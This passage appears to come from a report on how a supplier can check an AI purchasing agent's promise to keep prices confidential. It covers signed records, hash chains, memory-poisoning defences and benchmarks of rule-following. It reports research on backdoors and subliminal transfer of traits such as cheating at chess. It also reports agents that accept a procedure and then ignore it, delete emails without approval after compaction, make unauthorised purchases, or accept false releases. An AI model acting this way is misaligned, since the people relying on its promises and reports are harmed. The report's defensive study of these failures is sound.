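Undisclosed earlier training is the largest gap for the supplier. A manufacturer could prove that it fine-tuned a public model on 3,000 examples of discretion even if that model already contained a hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive further training, so the supplier would still have to decide how much to trust whoever trained the public model.

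### What public summaries show

Most counterparties will see only what developers publish. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers describe this content by broad categories, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated data.

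Such a summary would hardly help the supplier confirm the promise, though it might help a newspaper find out whether a developer scraped its site. It describes sources rather than individual examples, and it comes with no proof. At 500 tokens each, 3,000 conversations come to 1.5 million tokens, less than four millionths of the 400 billion used to train even the small model of Donaghy and colleagues. A manufacturer that only fine-tunes a model will usually not have to publish a summary, because the Commission's guidelines treat it as a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

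The entry on users' data does matter to the supplier. If the developer trains on conversations with its models, prices that the supplier sends to the manufacturer's agent could end up in the weights of a later model and get out that way, even if the agent keeps its promise.

### Lessons that the data never mention

The model may have learned something other than discretion from the 3,000 conversations, even if the auditor has established their provenance and the supplier has read them all and found nothing else.

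In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats. The instruction had subtly changed which numbers the first copy picked, and the second copy acquired the preference by learning to imitate them.

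Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size, and it disappeared when fine-tuning changed all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. One model that had learned from a copy with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training. With no instructions, the figure was 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

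In later experiments, more than simple preferences passed this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to count letters and then fine-tuned another copy on its answers to unrelated questions. The second copy's accuracy at counting rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, the first copy replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A copy trained on its number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with men's names. In a third experiment, a tendency to cheat at chess passed to the copy, which tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

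These results do not refute Nief and colleagues, because every copy learned through LoRA. In several experiments the copies also learned from the first model's next-token probabilities, which contain more information than the text alone. The transfer was partial in every case.

The supplier cannot dismiss subliminal learning even if it is confined to LoRA, because the fine-tuning audits of Xia and colleagues and the proofs of Liao and Akgül all deal with LoRA. The fine-tuning method whose provenance is easiest to check is therefore also the one in which data are known to pass on traits that are not apparent in the data.

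Asking who wrote the examples might help, though reading them more closely would not. In the original study, a preference passed between copies of the same model but not between models built on different base models. If people or a model from an unrelated family wrote the 3,000 conversations, this route is much less of a concern. Nief and colleagues also cite work in which the effect vanished when training skipped the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed. A developer could filter out those tokens if it still has the model that wrote the data.

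A model can also generalize in unwanted ways from data whose meaning is clear. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad conduct can make a model behave badly in general. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the fine-tuning data. The models inferred both using knowledge from earlier training. A search of that data for suspicious examples would find nothing, because each example is harmless by itself.

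### What 3,000 examples are worth

The conversations are good evidence of intent. Thousands of examples of a model withholding a firm's prices would not be in a fine-tuning set unless somebody had decided that the agent should behave this way and paid for them.

The supplier can also use the examples to check what the developer took "disclose" to mean. If the model in the examples refuses to quote a price but tells a rival that a bid of 92 would win, the supplier can spot the problem before sharing anything. The examples should also include cases in which someone falsely claims to be authorised, and cases in which the agent rightly discusses the prices with the manufacturer's own staff.

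The examples are weaker evidence of conduct. Suppose half of the agents that would keep the promise were trained on such examples, and one in ten of those that would break it were too. Finding the examples then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises k from 0.6 to 0.88. But a dishonest manufacturer that knows suppliers look for the examples can easily include 3,000 such conversations as cover. If four in ten promise-breaking agents had been trained on them, the ratio would be 1.25 and k would rise only to 0.65.

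An experiment can test the effect of the training data. In the letter-counting study, Dubiński and colleagues trained a control copy on an ordinary model's answers to the same questions. Its accuracy stayed at 27%, so the improvement in the other copy must have come from who wrote the answers. The supplier's auditor could likewise fine-tune two copies of the agent's starting model, one on the 3,000 conversations and one on ordinary purchasing conversations, and put both through the same staged offers from competitors. If the first copy leaks far less often, the 3,000 conversations are having the intended effect.

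This is practical for fine-tuning, since the 100-step run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about six minutes, but nobody could do it for training a large model from scratch. Like any behavioural test, the comparison could also miss a hidden trigger in the starting model.

### When the manufacturer trains the model again

All of this evidence concerns one set of weights. Suppose that in month four the manufacturer fine-tunes the agent on its recent purchasing emails. The new weights have a different hash, so the old proof no longer covers them. (Whether the manufacturer is running the weights it showed is a separate matter.)

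The old examples may also lose their influence. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of particular texts fades as it trains on others. A habit may outlast the memory of the texts that produced it, but the supplier cannot count on it lasting twelve months. Buyers often quote one vendor's price to another to get a discount, and training on a few hundred such emails would teach the agent to do what it promised not to do.

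Provenance checks are fairly easy to extend to later rounds of fine-tuning. A proof like that of Akgül and colleagues links the hash of the starting weights to the hash of the finished ones, so a new proof can begin where the last one ended. An auditor with access can instead repeat the new fine-tuning, as before. The effect of the data must be tested again after each round, because data that did no harm to one version of the model may still undo the next version's discretion. The supplier could ask the manufacturer to mix the 3,000 conversations into every later round and to repeat the staged offers before the new weights go into service.

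## Signed and inspectable records of a commitment

Retraining an agent can invalidate what the supplier learned about the agent's weights, but it does not change a promise that the parties wrote down outside the model. A written record can name the supplier, define "disclose" and give an end date, and the supplier can read it without special tools. The supplier still needs to know who approved the record and whether anyone has changed it since. A signed record, a stored statement with a cryptographic signature, provides evidence on both points.

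### What the record should contain

The record needs the six parts of a commitment that Tang and colleagues list, and a few more that make it easier to check.

| Field | Entry in the example | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The manufacturer, acting through its purchasing agent | A court can order a company to pay, but not an agent |
| Creditor | The supplier | Shows who may enforce or release the promise |
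| Condition | The supplier sends the price list with a stated hash | Ties the promise to one particular list |
| Promise | Not to give any other seller of parts a price, or a hint that would help it estimate one | Covers advice such as "bid 8% lower" |
| Exceptions | The manufacturer's purchasing staff; disclosure that a court orders | Prevents disputes over ordinary use |
| Window | Until 10 December 2027 | Fixes the end date |
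| Release | Only a message that the supplier has signed | Stops the manufacturer from releasing itself |
| Version | Hashes of this text, the model and the agent's instructions | Identifies what the supplier tested |
| Random number | A long number, new for each record | Stops outsiders from guessing the contents from the hash |
| Signatures | The manufacturer's and the supplier's | Show that both approved the same text |

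The IETF draft *Identity Accord* (2026), which is not an adopted internet standard, proposes a format for signed agreements and describes a mutual non-disclosure agreement that two firms sign. Anyone can check the agreement against the firms' public identity logs and a published hash of the text.

A promise that an auditor infers from weights is much vaguer than a signed record. The auditor might report that the agent refused all 300 staged requests for prices, but the supplier still wouldn't know whether the agent counts distributors as competitors. The weights would also be unlikely to contain an end date for this bargain. However, an agent that follows an exactly worded record to the letter may treat everything the record omits as permitted, while a trained habit of discretion might cover a kind of hint that nobody thought to list.

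The record therefore establishes the terms of the commitment directly, but only partly establishes who holds it, how long it lasts and who can override it. It identifies the system that should keep the promise, the date the promise ends and the only party who can release the system from it. It cannot show that this system is the one answering a competitor in March, that the note will still be in memory then, or that nobody else can extract the prices.

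The record is weak evidence that the commitment governs the model's behavior, because the model may not obey it. A signature does make a breach easier to prove, which gives a dishonest manufacturer something to lose by signing. If every honest manufacturer would sign and two thirds of dishonest ones would too, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of honesty and raises the supplier's k from 0.6 to 0.69.

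### How a signed log exposes a change

The manufacturer signs a record with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a related public key for checking the signature. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The manufacturer signs the number 4 by raising it to the seventh power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by cubing 16 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the check fails, and making a new signature requires the 7. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real keys are far too long for that.

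A record is much longer than one number, so the software reduces it to a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint used to identify training data, and signs the hash.

A hash chain reveals when someone has removed a record from a log, because each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. Signing each record separately would not reveal this. The log below uses a toy hash that can be checked with a calculator. Each entry's number is added to the previous hash, and the last four digits of the sum's square become the new hash. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. The last column shows what happens if someone changes the promise from 12 months to 6.

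| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent promises confidentiality for 12 months | 0144 | 0036 |
| 2. Supplier sends 240 prices | 7456 | 6176 |
| 3. Agent refuses 1 request from a competitor | 6849 | 5329 |
| 4. Manufacturer orders 500 parts | 7801 | 7241 |

If the forger changes only the first entry, it no longer matches its stored hash of 0144. A more careful forger recalculates the whole column of hashes, which makes the log consistent again but changes its final hash from 7801 to 7241. A supplier will notice this if it wrote down the original final hash. Otherwise it cannot tell the two logs apart, especially if the forger is the manufacturer and can sign the new ending.

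The toy hash has only 10,000 possible values, so a forger could quickly find a false log that also ends in 7801. SHA-256, a standard hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

To check a chain, the supplier has to go through every entry, including the manufacturer's dealings with other firms. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. With four entries, it combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2, combines those of 3 and 4, and then combines the two results. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the manufacturer gives the supplier the hash of entry 2 and the combined hash of 3 and 4. The supplier uses these and the hash of entry 1 to calculate the root, then compares it with the signed one. In a log of a million entries,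 the proof contains only 20 hashes, because doubling 20 times passes a million.

### When the signatures are valid but the record misleads

Because the agent runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer probably holds the agent's private key. If so, a signature in the agent's name shows only that someone with access to the key, possibly an employee, approved the text. An employee could also write a favorable record and backdate it. A signature from the manufacturer as a company is safer because the supplier then doesn't need to know which person or program used the key.

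The supplier should also countersign the record and keep a copy, so that neither side can alter the text without the other's key. Each side still has to guard its own key, because someone who stole the supplier's key could sign a release from the commitment.

Public timestamps make backdating harder. The parties can publish the record's hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to edit, or send it to a service that signs it along with the time. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes that every agent publish a hash of its signed policy this way before it starts work. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Blockchain Efforts Redefine Document Integrity in ADR Cases* describes a blockchain service for registering contracts and evidence. A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain time, but the manufacturer could still have registered a contradictory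 text on the same day, and the supplier has to trust the service's clock or the blockchain's security.

Another danger is that the manufacturer keeps two logs, both properly signed. It shows the supplier the one with the promise and runs the agent from the other. Independent witnesses can make this difficult. Each witness signs the log's root as the log grows, checks that the new log extends the old one, and refuses to sign two different roots for the same length. If the supplier requires signatures from t of n witnesses, two conflicting logs can both qualify only if at least

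2t − n

witnesses sign both. When the supplier requires three out of five, one dishonest witness is enough. When it requires four out of five, the manufacturer needs three. This works only if the witnesses are independent of one another and the agent's own software rejects any log that lacks their signatures.

The manufacturer could also restore an old copy of the log from before the promise. Everything in the copy is genuine, so only someone who has kept a later root can tell that it is out of date. Each month, the supplier could choose a new random number and have the manufacturer sign it together with the current root, so that an old signature can't be reused. The supplier would then check that the log extends the one it saw last time. But the manufacturer could still run the agent from the old copy for an afternoon between checks.

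Omission is the hardest problem to catch. If the agent gives a competitor the prices and the software never logs the message, the chain and the tree show no gap. An IETF draft on records of AI activity requires exactly one outcome for every attempt. This rule exposes a recorded attempt that has no outcome, but not an attempt that nobody recorded. To detect an unrecorded message, the supplier needs a record from someone else who handled it, such as the manufacturer's email provider.

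### Protecting the agent's own memory

The agent works from the notes in its memory, so a countersigned copy in the supplier's files does not help if someone tampers with those notes. Outsiders can tamper with them through memory poisoning, which means inserting text that misleads the agent later.

Research on defences is recent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems. None of the 12 defences it compared covered the integrity of memory. It recommends that every new memory entry record the user's original intent, the step of the agent's plan, and the limited permission that authorised the entry, so that people could trace a bad entry and withdraw whatever depended on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of 71 works, still found little reporting of tamper-evident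 agent records.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) presents a system of this kind. Each memory entry is signed and contains its author, the time, a random number, hashes of its source and of the prompt at that time, and references to the earlier entries it drew on. A Merkle tree covers all the entries. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the evidence of the original in place.

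Signatures alone are not enough because an agent can unknowingly sign a false statement. For example, it might read on a competitor's website that the supplier has made its prices public, and save a summary of the page. The summary has the agent's valid signature but doesn't show where the claim came from. MemLineage therefore estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an untrusted entry's influence is above a threshold, the new entry is untrusted too, and the software blocks sensitive actions that rely on it, such as sending an email.

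Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of poisoning. All three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. These tests used scripts instead of a real model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would succeed in use. In a small test with real models, gpt-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still plausibly be as high as 16%. Speed is not an obstacle, since writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took less than 0.1.

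The protection weakens as agents summarise their own summaries. If the first summary has an influence score of 0.9 and each later score is 0.7 times the one before, the fifth score is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system drops the link to the untrusted source and treats the fifth summary as trusted. An operator can lower the threshold if it expects long chains. MemLineage also assumes that the private keys and the host computer are safe, so it protects the manufacturer's agent from outsiders but does not protect the supplier from the manufacturer.

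In August, Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, addressed false notes about what an agent has already done. A planted note might say that the agent has confirmed with the supplier that it may release the prices. Under their design, the trusted software that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate log, and the agent may skip the confirmation only if this log shows that it took place. Each log entry ends with a value

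mᵢ = HMACₖ(action, subject, step number, mᵢ₋₁),

where HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key k. Someone who can write to the agent's memory but does not have the key cannot add a false event to the log.

Rahman and Kim gave models false notes, in ordinary wording, claiming that a required safety check was complete. GPT-4o skipped the check in 295 of 300 trials with no defence, in all 300 with an earlier defence that looks for suspicious phrases, and in none with the separate log. The log also never blocked an agent that had done the check, while the earlier defence blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B skipped the check in only 133 of 300 undefended trials, apparently because it often missed what the notes implied. All the models tested date from 2024, but the log should work with newer ones because it does not rely on the model's judgement.

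This log would not convince the supplier, because the same secret key both creates and checks an HMAC. Anyone who can check the log, including the manufacturer, can also forge it. To give outsiders evidence, the software would have to sign the latest value with a private key and send the signed value to a witness.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection to records stored in the memory they are meant to authenticate. It considers an investigator who has only a copy of an agent's memory, which an attacker may have rewritten. Fields that state who wrote an entry and when are then circular evidence, because the attacker could have edited them too.

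MemMark instead hides a label in a memory system's choices. When the system saves a fact, it often has several equally good options, such as which older note to link or how to phrase the new one. MemMark uses a secret key to pick among them without changing how often each option comes up overall. Someone with the key can later test whether the choices in the memory match it. In experiments with two memory systems and three models, MemMark recovered all of a 40-bit label from the copied memory alone. Signed metadata recovered none, but the comparison is lopsided because the metadata system never hid a label in the choices. With MemMark, accuracy on questions about past conversations stayed at 99.6% of its normal level.

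The objection matters less for a record that the supplier has countersigned, because an attacker who controls the manufacturer's memory cannot forge the supplier's signature. But the attacker can delete the record or restore a memory from before it existed. MemMark would not help the supplier much, because the memory's owner holds the key and the supplier would depend on the manufacturer or a third party to run the test. Even a successful test would show only which system wrote the memory, not whether its contents are true.

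### Signed permission to spend money

Signed records for agents are more developed in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shop check that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, from PYMNTS, reports that Google donated the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which will develop it further.

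In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs the proposed order. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy that order, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both mandates include a hash of the signed order, so nobody can reuse them for a different order. The shop's signature must contain randomness, which stops outsiders from guessing the order by hashing likely ones.

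A customer who is present sees the final order and signs both mandates. A customer who will be absent signs a set of limits in advance, together with the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final order with its own key, and the shop checks that the order fits the limits. The customer must approve through software with no language model in it, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker.

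The shop and the payment companies return signed receipts. In a dispute, a checker recalculates the hashes and confirms that the mandates and receipts match. Together, these records prove what the shop offered, what the customer's key approved and, if the customer was absent, which agent's key placed the order. They do not prove that the limits reflect what the customer asked for, because the agent drafts the mandates and the specification does not cover how the agent interprets the request.

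In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (August 2026), the AI lecturer Aashis Luitel describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, yet none of them links the charge to the instruction. AP2 supplies some of the missing links, but it does not settle who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. Who bears the loss is a serious question for American consumers because, as Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a consumer authorised a payment if they gave the agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent went beyond what they wanted.

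The supplier can fill the other two gaps by adding a field to the record specifying how long both sides must keep their copies and how each can demand the other's. But it cannot copy AP2's main strength, which is that a shop has good reason to check a mandate before handing over goods, because it might otherwise not get paid. A competitor that receives the supplier's prices has no reason to ask whether the agent had permission to send them.

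### Proof of the agreed terms

A payment mandate shows what an agent could spend, but not which contract terms applied. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, from June 2026, describes an open standard for recording those terms. Before an agent commits to a deal, it retrieves the terms and checks them against the hash that the other side has quoted. The software records the hash with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can hash its own copy and compare the result with the recorded hash, without trusting the other's files. The association helps run the protocol and says it "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only proves what the agreement was.

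The supplier needs the promise before it shows its prices, so a hash that arrives with the payment comes too late. *Level 3* of the Legal Context Protocol suits the supplier better because it lets the seller require the buyer's agent to sign the terms before they do business. The seller then returns a receipt that includes the buyer's signature. The documentation suggests this option for confidential terms.

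The manufacturer could still dispute its signature on a document with a verified hash by saying that someone stole its key or that the agent had no authority to agree to such terms. The same documentation's claim that the signer cannot repudiate such a signature is therefore too strong. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* concedes the point about authority, and notes that no binding ruling has yet decided whether an agent that merely transacts under published terms has accepted them for its owner. The supplier can avoid most of this doubt by having a manager at the manufacturer sign the record as well.

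A hash is useless if both sides lose the text. The Legal Context Protocol site describes a service that automatically stores public terms where anyone can retrieve them, but not private terms such as the supplier's. The supplier should therefore keep the full record, with both signatures, until it can no longer sue over a breach.

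## Whether the AI follows what its memory says

A countersigned record would help the supplier in court, but it protects the prices only if the agent acts on the copy in its own memory. Suppose the agent saved this copy when it made the promise and nobody has tampered with it. In month three, a competitor asks the agent what other firms charge. Five steps have to work for the saved copy to stop the agent from answering.

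| Step | How it can fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The software retrieves the note | It searches for notes that resemble the competitor's message and misses this one | A log of searches and results |
| The note enters the model's input | A summary of earlier text leaves it out | A copy of the exact text sent to the model |
| The model understands the note | It decides that a distributor is not a competitor | Sample cases for the model to judge |
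| The note outranks other instructions | A manager's request for a quick price comparison wins | Staged conflicts between the note and other instructions |
| The model acts on the note at the right moment | It can recite the note but answers the competitor anyway | Staged enquiries that do not mention the promise, checked against a log of sent messages |

Suppose the steps work 99%, 98%, 99%, 95% and 97% of the time. These figures are invented. If failures at different steps are independent, the probability that all five work is

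0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885.

Each step works at least 95% of the time, but the result for a single enquiry is already below the 0.9 that the supplier needs for the whole year. Failures are probably not independent, because a very long conversation makes several steps harder at once. All five steps would work 88% of the time if failures never coincided, and up to 95%, the rate of the least reliable step, if they coincided as much as possible. A failure does not always cause a leak, since the model may decline to share prices even without the note.

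### Remembering at the right moment

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something when the time comes. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in language models. In one case, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and then says they have arrived. A good assistant should mention the cello without being asked.

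GPT-4o answered direct questions about such facts correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It gave unprompted reminders over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations, but under 40% of the time in the longest. Asking the agent whether it remembers its promise is therefore a poor test of whether it will keep the promise.

Models also missed more reminders when the user's last message contained another request. GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 73% of ordinary cases but only 37% of cases with another request. A competitor could exploit this by asking about delivery times, a contact name and, in passing, what other firms pay. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did much better, at 98% and 92%, but it often gave reminders after the problem had been solved. Such excess caution would not hurt the supplier, but the manufacturer would be annoyed if the agent refused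 to discuss prices with the manufacturer's own staff.

The wording of the note also matters. When users explicitly asked for a reminder instead of just mentioning a fact, GPT-4.1's success on cases like the cello rose from 57% to 100%. So the supplier's note should state what the agent must not do, not just that the prices are confidential.

Many memory systems retrieve notes by their similarity to the latest message. In three of TriggerBench's five categories, more than 94% of the triggering messages shared no content words with the fact the model needed to recall. GPT-4.1 handled 60% of all cases correctly with the whole conversation in its input and 52% with only the parts retrieved by a similarity search. A system that always kept key facts in the input reached 62%. GPT-4o did much better on cases about rules, scoring around 90% even in the longest conversations, because the triggering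 message usually repeated words from the rule. A competitor who asks for the supplier's prices would probably trigger retrieval of the note, but one who asks whether a bid of 92 would win might not. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by keeping the note in every input.

An AI has to keep some promises without a message to prompt it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) gave agents 81 tasks to carry out at the right moments in a simulated week while doing other things. Some tasks changed along the way, and some cues appeared only if the agent checked a clock or an inbox. The study tested eight models in eight setups, using a score that penalises both missed and mistimed actions. In the best setup, the average score was 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. In every setup, the agents completed at most half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day and at most half of those that had changed.

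Automatic reminders every half hour raised the number of wrong actions from 199 to 489, while a to-do list that the agent kept itself lowered it to 134. A promise of silence is easier to keep than most of these tasks because the competitor's message is itself a reminder. If the agent also promised to delete the price list on 10 December 2027, the manufacturer should use ordinary scheduling software to start the deletion.

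### Agreeing and then doing something else

An agent can break an instruction moments after accepting it, which forgetting cannot explain. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models to check 50 files and recorded whether they opened each one individually, as instructed. No model did so in any of the 60 sessions with the default wording. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then processed the files in a batch.

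This result is weaker than it looks. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which hardly rules out reading them in a batch. When the wording forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 always complied, but GPT-4o never did. A single correction also fixed all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Shin's evidence on detection is more useful to the supplier. Nine people read only what the models had written, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 sessions that had followed the instruction. Anyone with the log of tool calls can tell at once which sessions followed it. Likewise, if the agent says in June that it has told nobody, the supplier should ask for the log of outgoing messages.

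### Rules that disappear in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation nears that limit, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, often written by the model. This is called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent unaware of what the summary left out has little reason to look for it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect of compaction on compliance with nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while they could see its full text. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of episodes. They broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 38% of those it omitted. Chen used very short summaries, which make the problem worse. The violation rate was 28% with a 15-word limit and 7% with a 300-word limit.

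Whether an AI system follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. If the manufacturer uses a cheaper model for summaries, testing only the main model could miss the risk.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of losing rules from the effect of shortening the text. Agents stayed within their limits when the shortened text kept the rules, but exceeded those limits in 87% of cases when it left the rules out.

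Repeating a rule after compaction does not always make an agent follow it again. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 13 of 100 when the user's next message repeated the rule. In Chen's tests, by contrast, reinserting the rule after compaction brought violations back to zero. The supplier therefore needs a test of the specific agent it will deal with.

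Frontier models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions with users, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work or what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. A promise not to disclose prices resembles the instructions that summaries tend to drop, since the agent can finish its purchasing work without it.

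The remedy is to keep the promise out of the text that the software summarises. Wang and colleagues stored such constraints separately and added them back after each summary, which preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary methods. Chen found that summarising did no harm to rules in the operator's protected instructions, but violations rose by 45 percentage points when the same rules were stored as memory entries. To check the manufacturer's arrangement, the supplier could continue a test conversation until the software has summarised it several times, then send an enquiry while posing as a competitor.

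### Who can release the agent

Even when the agent can see the note, it may let the wrong person cancel the promise. For example, a purchasing manager could write, "The supplier says we can share its prices now." In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to such messages. They call the power to release a promise "standing". The creditor has standing, as does anyone the creditor names or the operator's policy authorises. Seniority alone does not give someone standing.

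Each test takes place in a simulated company chat. An employee, Alice, asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. The agent's promise is scripted and identical in every version of the test. Later, a message cancels the request. It may come from Alice, a delegate she has named, a peer, her manager or a bot.

The message can be a direct cancellation, a hint, a second-hand report that Alice has cancelled, or a claim that the action is impossible. The agent should ask Alice whether a second-hand report is true, and should check a claim of impossibility itself. In another version, Alice cancels and a peer then tells the agent to go ahead. The condition comes true after either a short or a long gap. The design has 15 situations, two gaps, two versions of the operator's instructions, eight tasks and three wordings, which makes 1,440 episodes.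 The results come from 1,080 of them, because the researchers used the rest to tune the experiment.

An agent can err by carrying out a promise after being validly released from it, or by dropping a promise because someone with no authority to release the agent told it to. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a written release policy first, then the result with one.

| Model | Carried out after a valid release | Dropped, without asking Alice, on the word of someone without standing | Correct overall |
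|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% | 25%, 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% | 32%, 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% | 36%, 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% | 35%, 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% | 29%, 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% | 50%, 81% |

Some dropped promises were simply forgotten. Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% says little about whom it obeys.

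The smaller models tended not to follow valid releases. After Alice cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the cancellation but still booked the room in 69% of runs. It did somewhat better when her delegate cancelled, booking the room in 56%.

The larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a peer directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. When the manager cancelled it, the figures were 97% and 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average in the table is much lower than these figures because it usually checked with Alice when a peer only hinted at a cancellation or when a bot sent the message.

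The one-paragraph written policy said that only the requester or someone they named could cancel a promise, that managers could not do so by default, and that the agent should check any other cancellation with the requester. The policy largely stopped the larger models from dropping promises improperly. It did little to help the smaller models remember valid releases, and GPT-6 Luna carried out released promises more often with the policy than without it.

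Most models also let a peer revive a promise that Alice had cancelled. Without the policy, five of the six did so in 67% to 100% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. The policy cut Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 72% to 11%, but the rates for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma were still about 90%.

To find out what information the agents lacked, Wei and colleagues showed them a reminder of whom the promise was owed to. This reduced improper releases in most models but made three models more likely to carry out a promise that Alice had cancelled, because the reminder still listed it as open. Adding the promise's current status to the reminder corrected much of this. They then let five models keep their own ledger of promises. Without the policy, these models recorded invalid cancellations as genuine in 42% to 85% of runs. GPT-6 Luna's overall accuracy was 83% with both the ledger and the policy, up from 49%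 with the policy alone.

When an agent has promised confidentiality, staying silent after the supplier has released it from the promise does the supplier no harm, but accepting a false release may give away the prices. The larger models are prone to this second, more dangerous error, though a written policy largely corrects it. Without the policy, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with Alice after 89% of second-hand reports from a peer and none from the manager, but it always checked once the policy was in place.

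The supplier should ask for such a policy in the agent's instructions and a status field in the note that records who changed it. It should also test the result, because these experiments used only scripted English conversations and promises to act, not promises to stay silent. Most runs had the models' reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the smaller models remembered releases better but, without the policy, accepted more improper releases.

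### When other memories pull against the promise

Everything else in the AI's memory also affects whether it follows the note. In the "layered mutability" experiment described earlier, Tallam restored an agent's cautious self-description, but about two thirds of the agent's shift towards quick, decisive answers remained. The tasks included approving a vendor's contract and handling a suspicious payment. On a ten-point scale, the agent scored 3.6 after the restoration for how well it fit its current description, compared with 7.0 for an agent that had never had the edited description.

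Tallam calls the small experiment a narrow proof of concept, and it also lacked a comparison agent that had the same conversations under the original description. The agent built up its memories while users rewarded speed and confidence, so those memories might have changed its behaviour even if nobody had edited the description. Either way, the accumulated memories apparently outweighed an instruction the agent could still see. A year of messages praising quick price comparisons might similarly weaken a note about confidentiality, so the supplier should test a copy of the agent with its accumulated memory rather than a fresh one.

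### What the note needs from the weights

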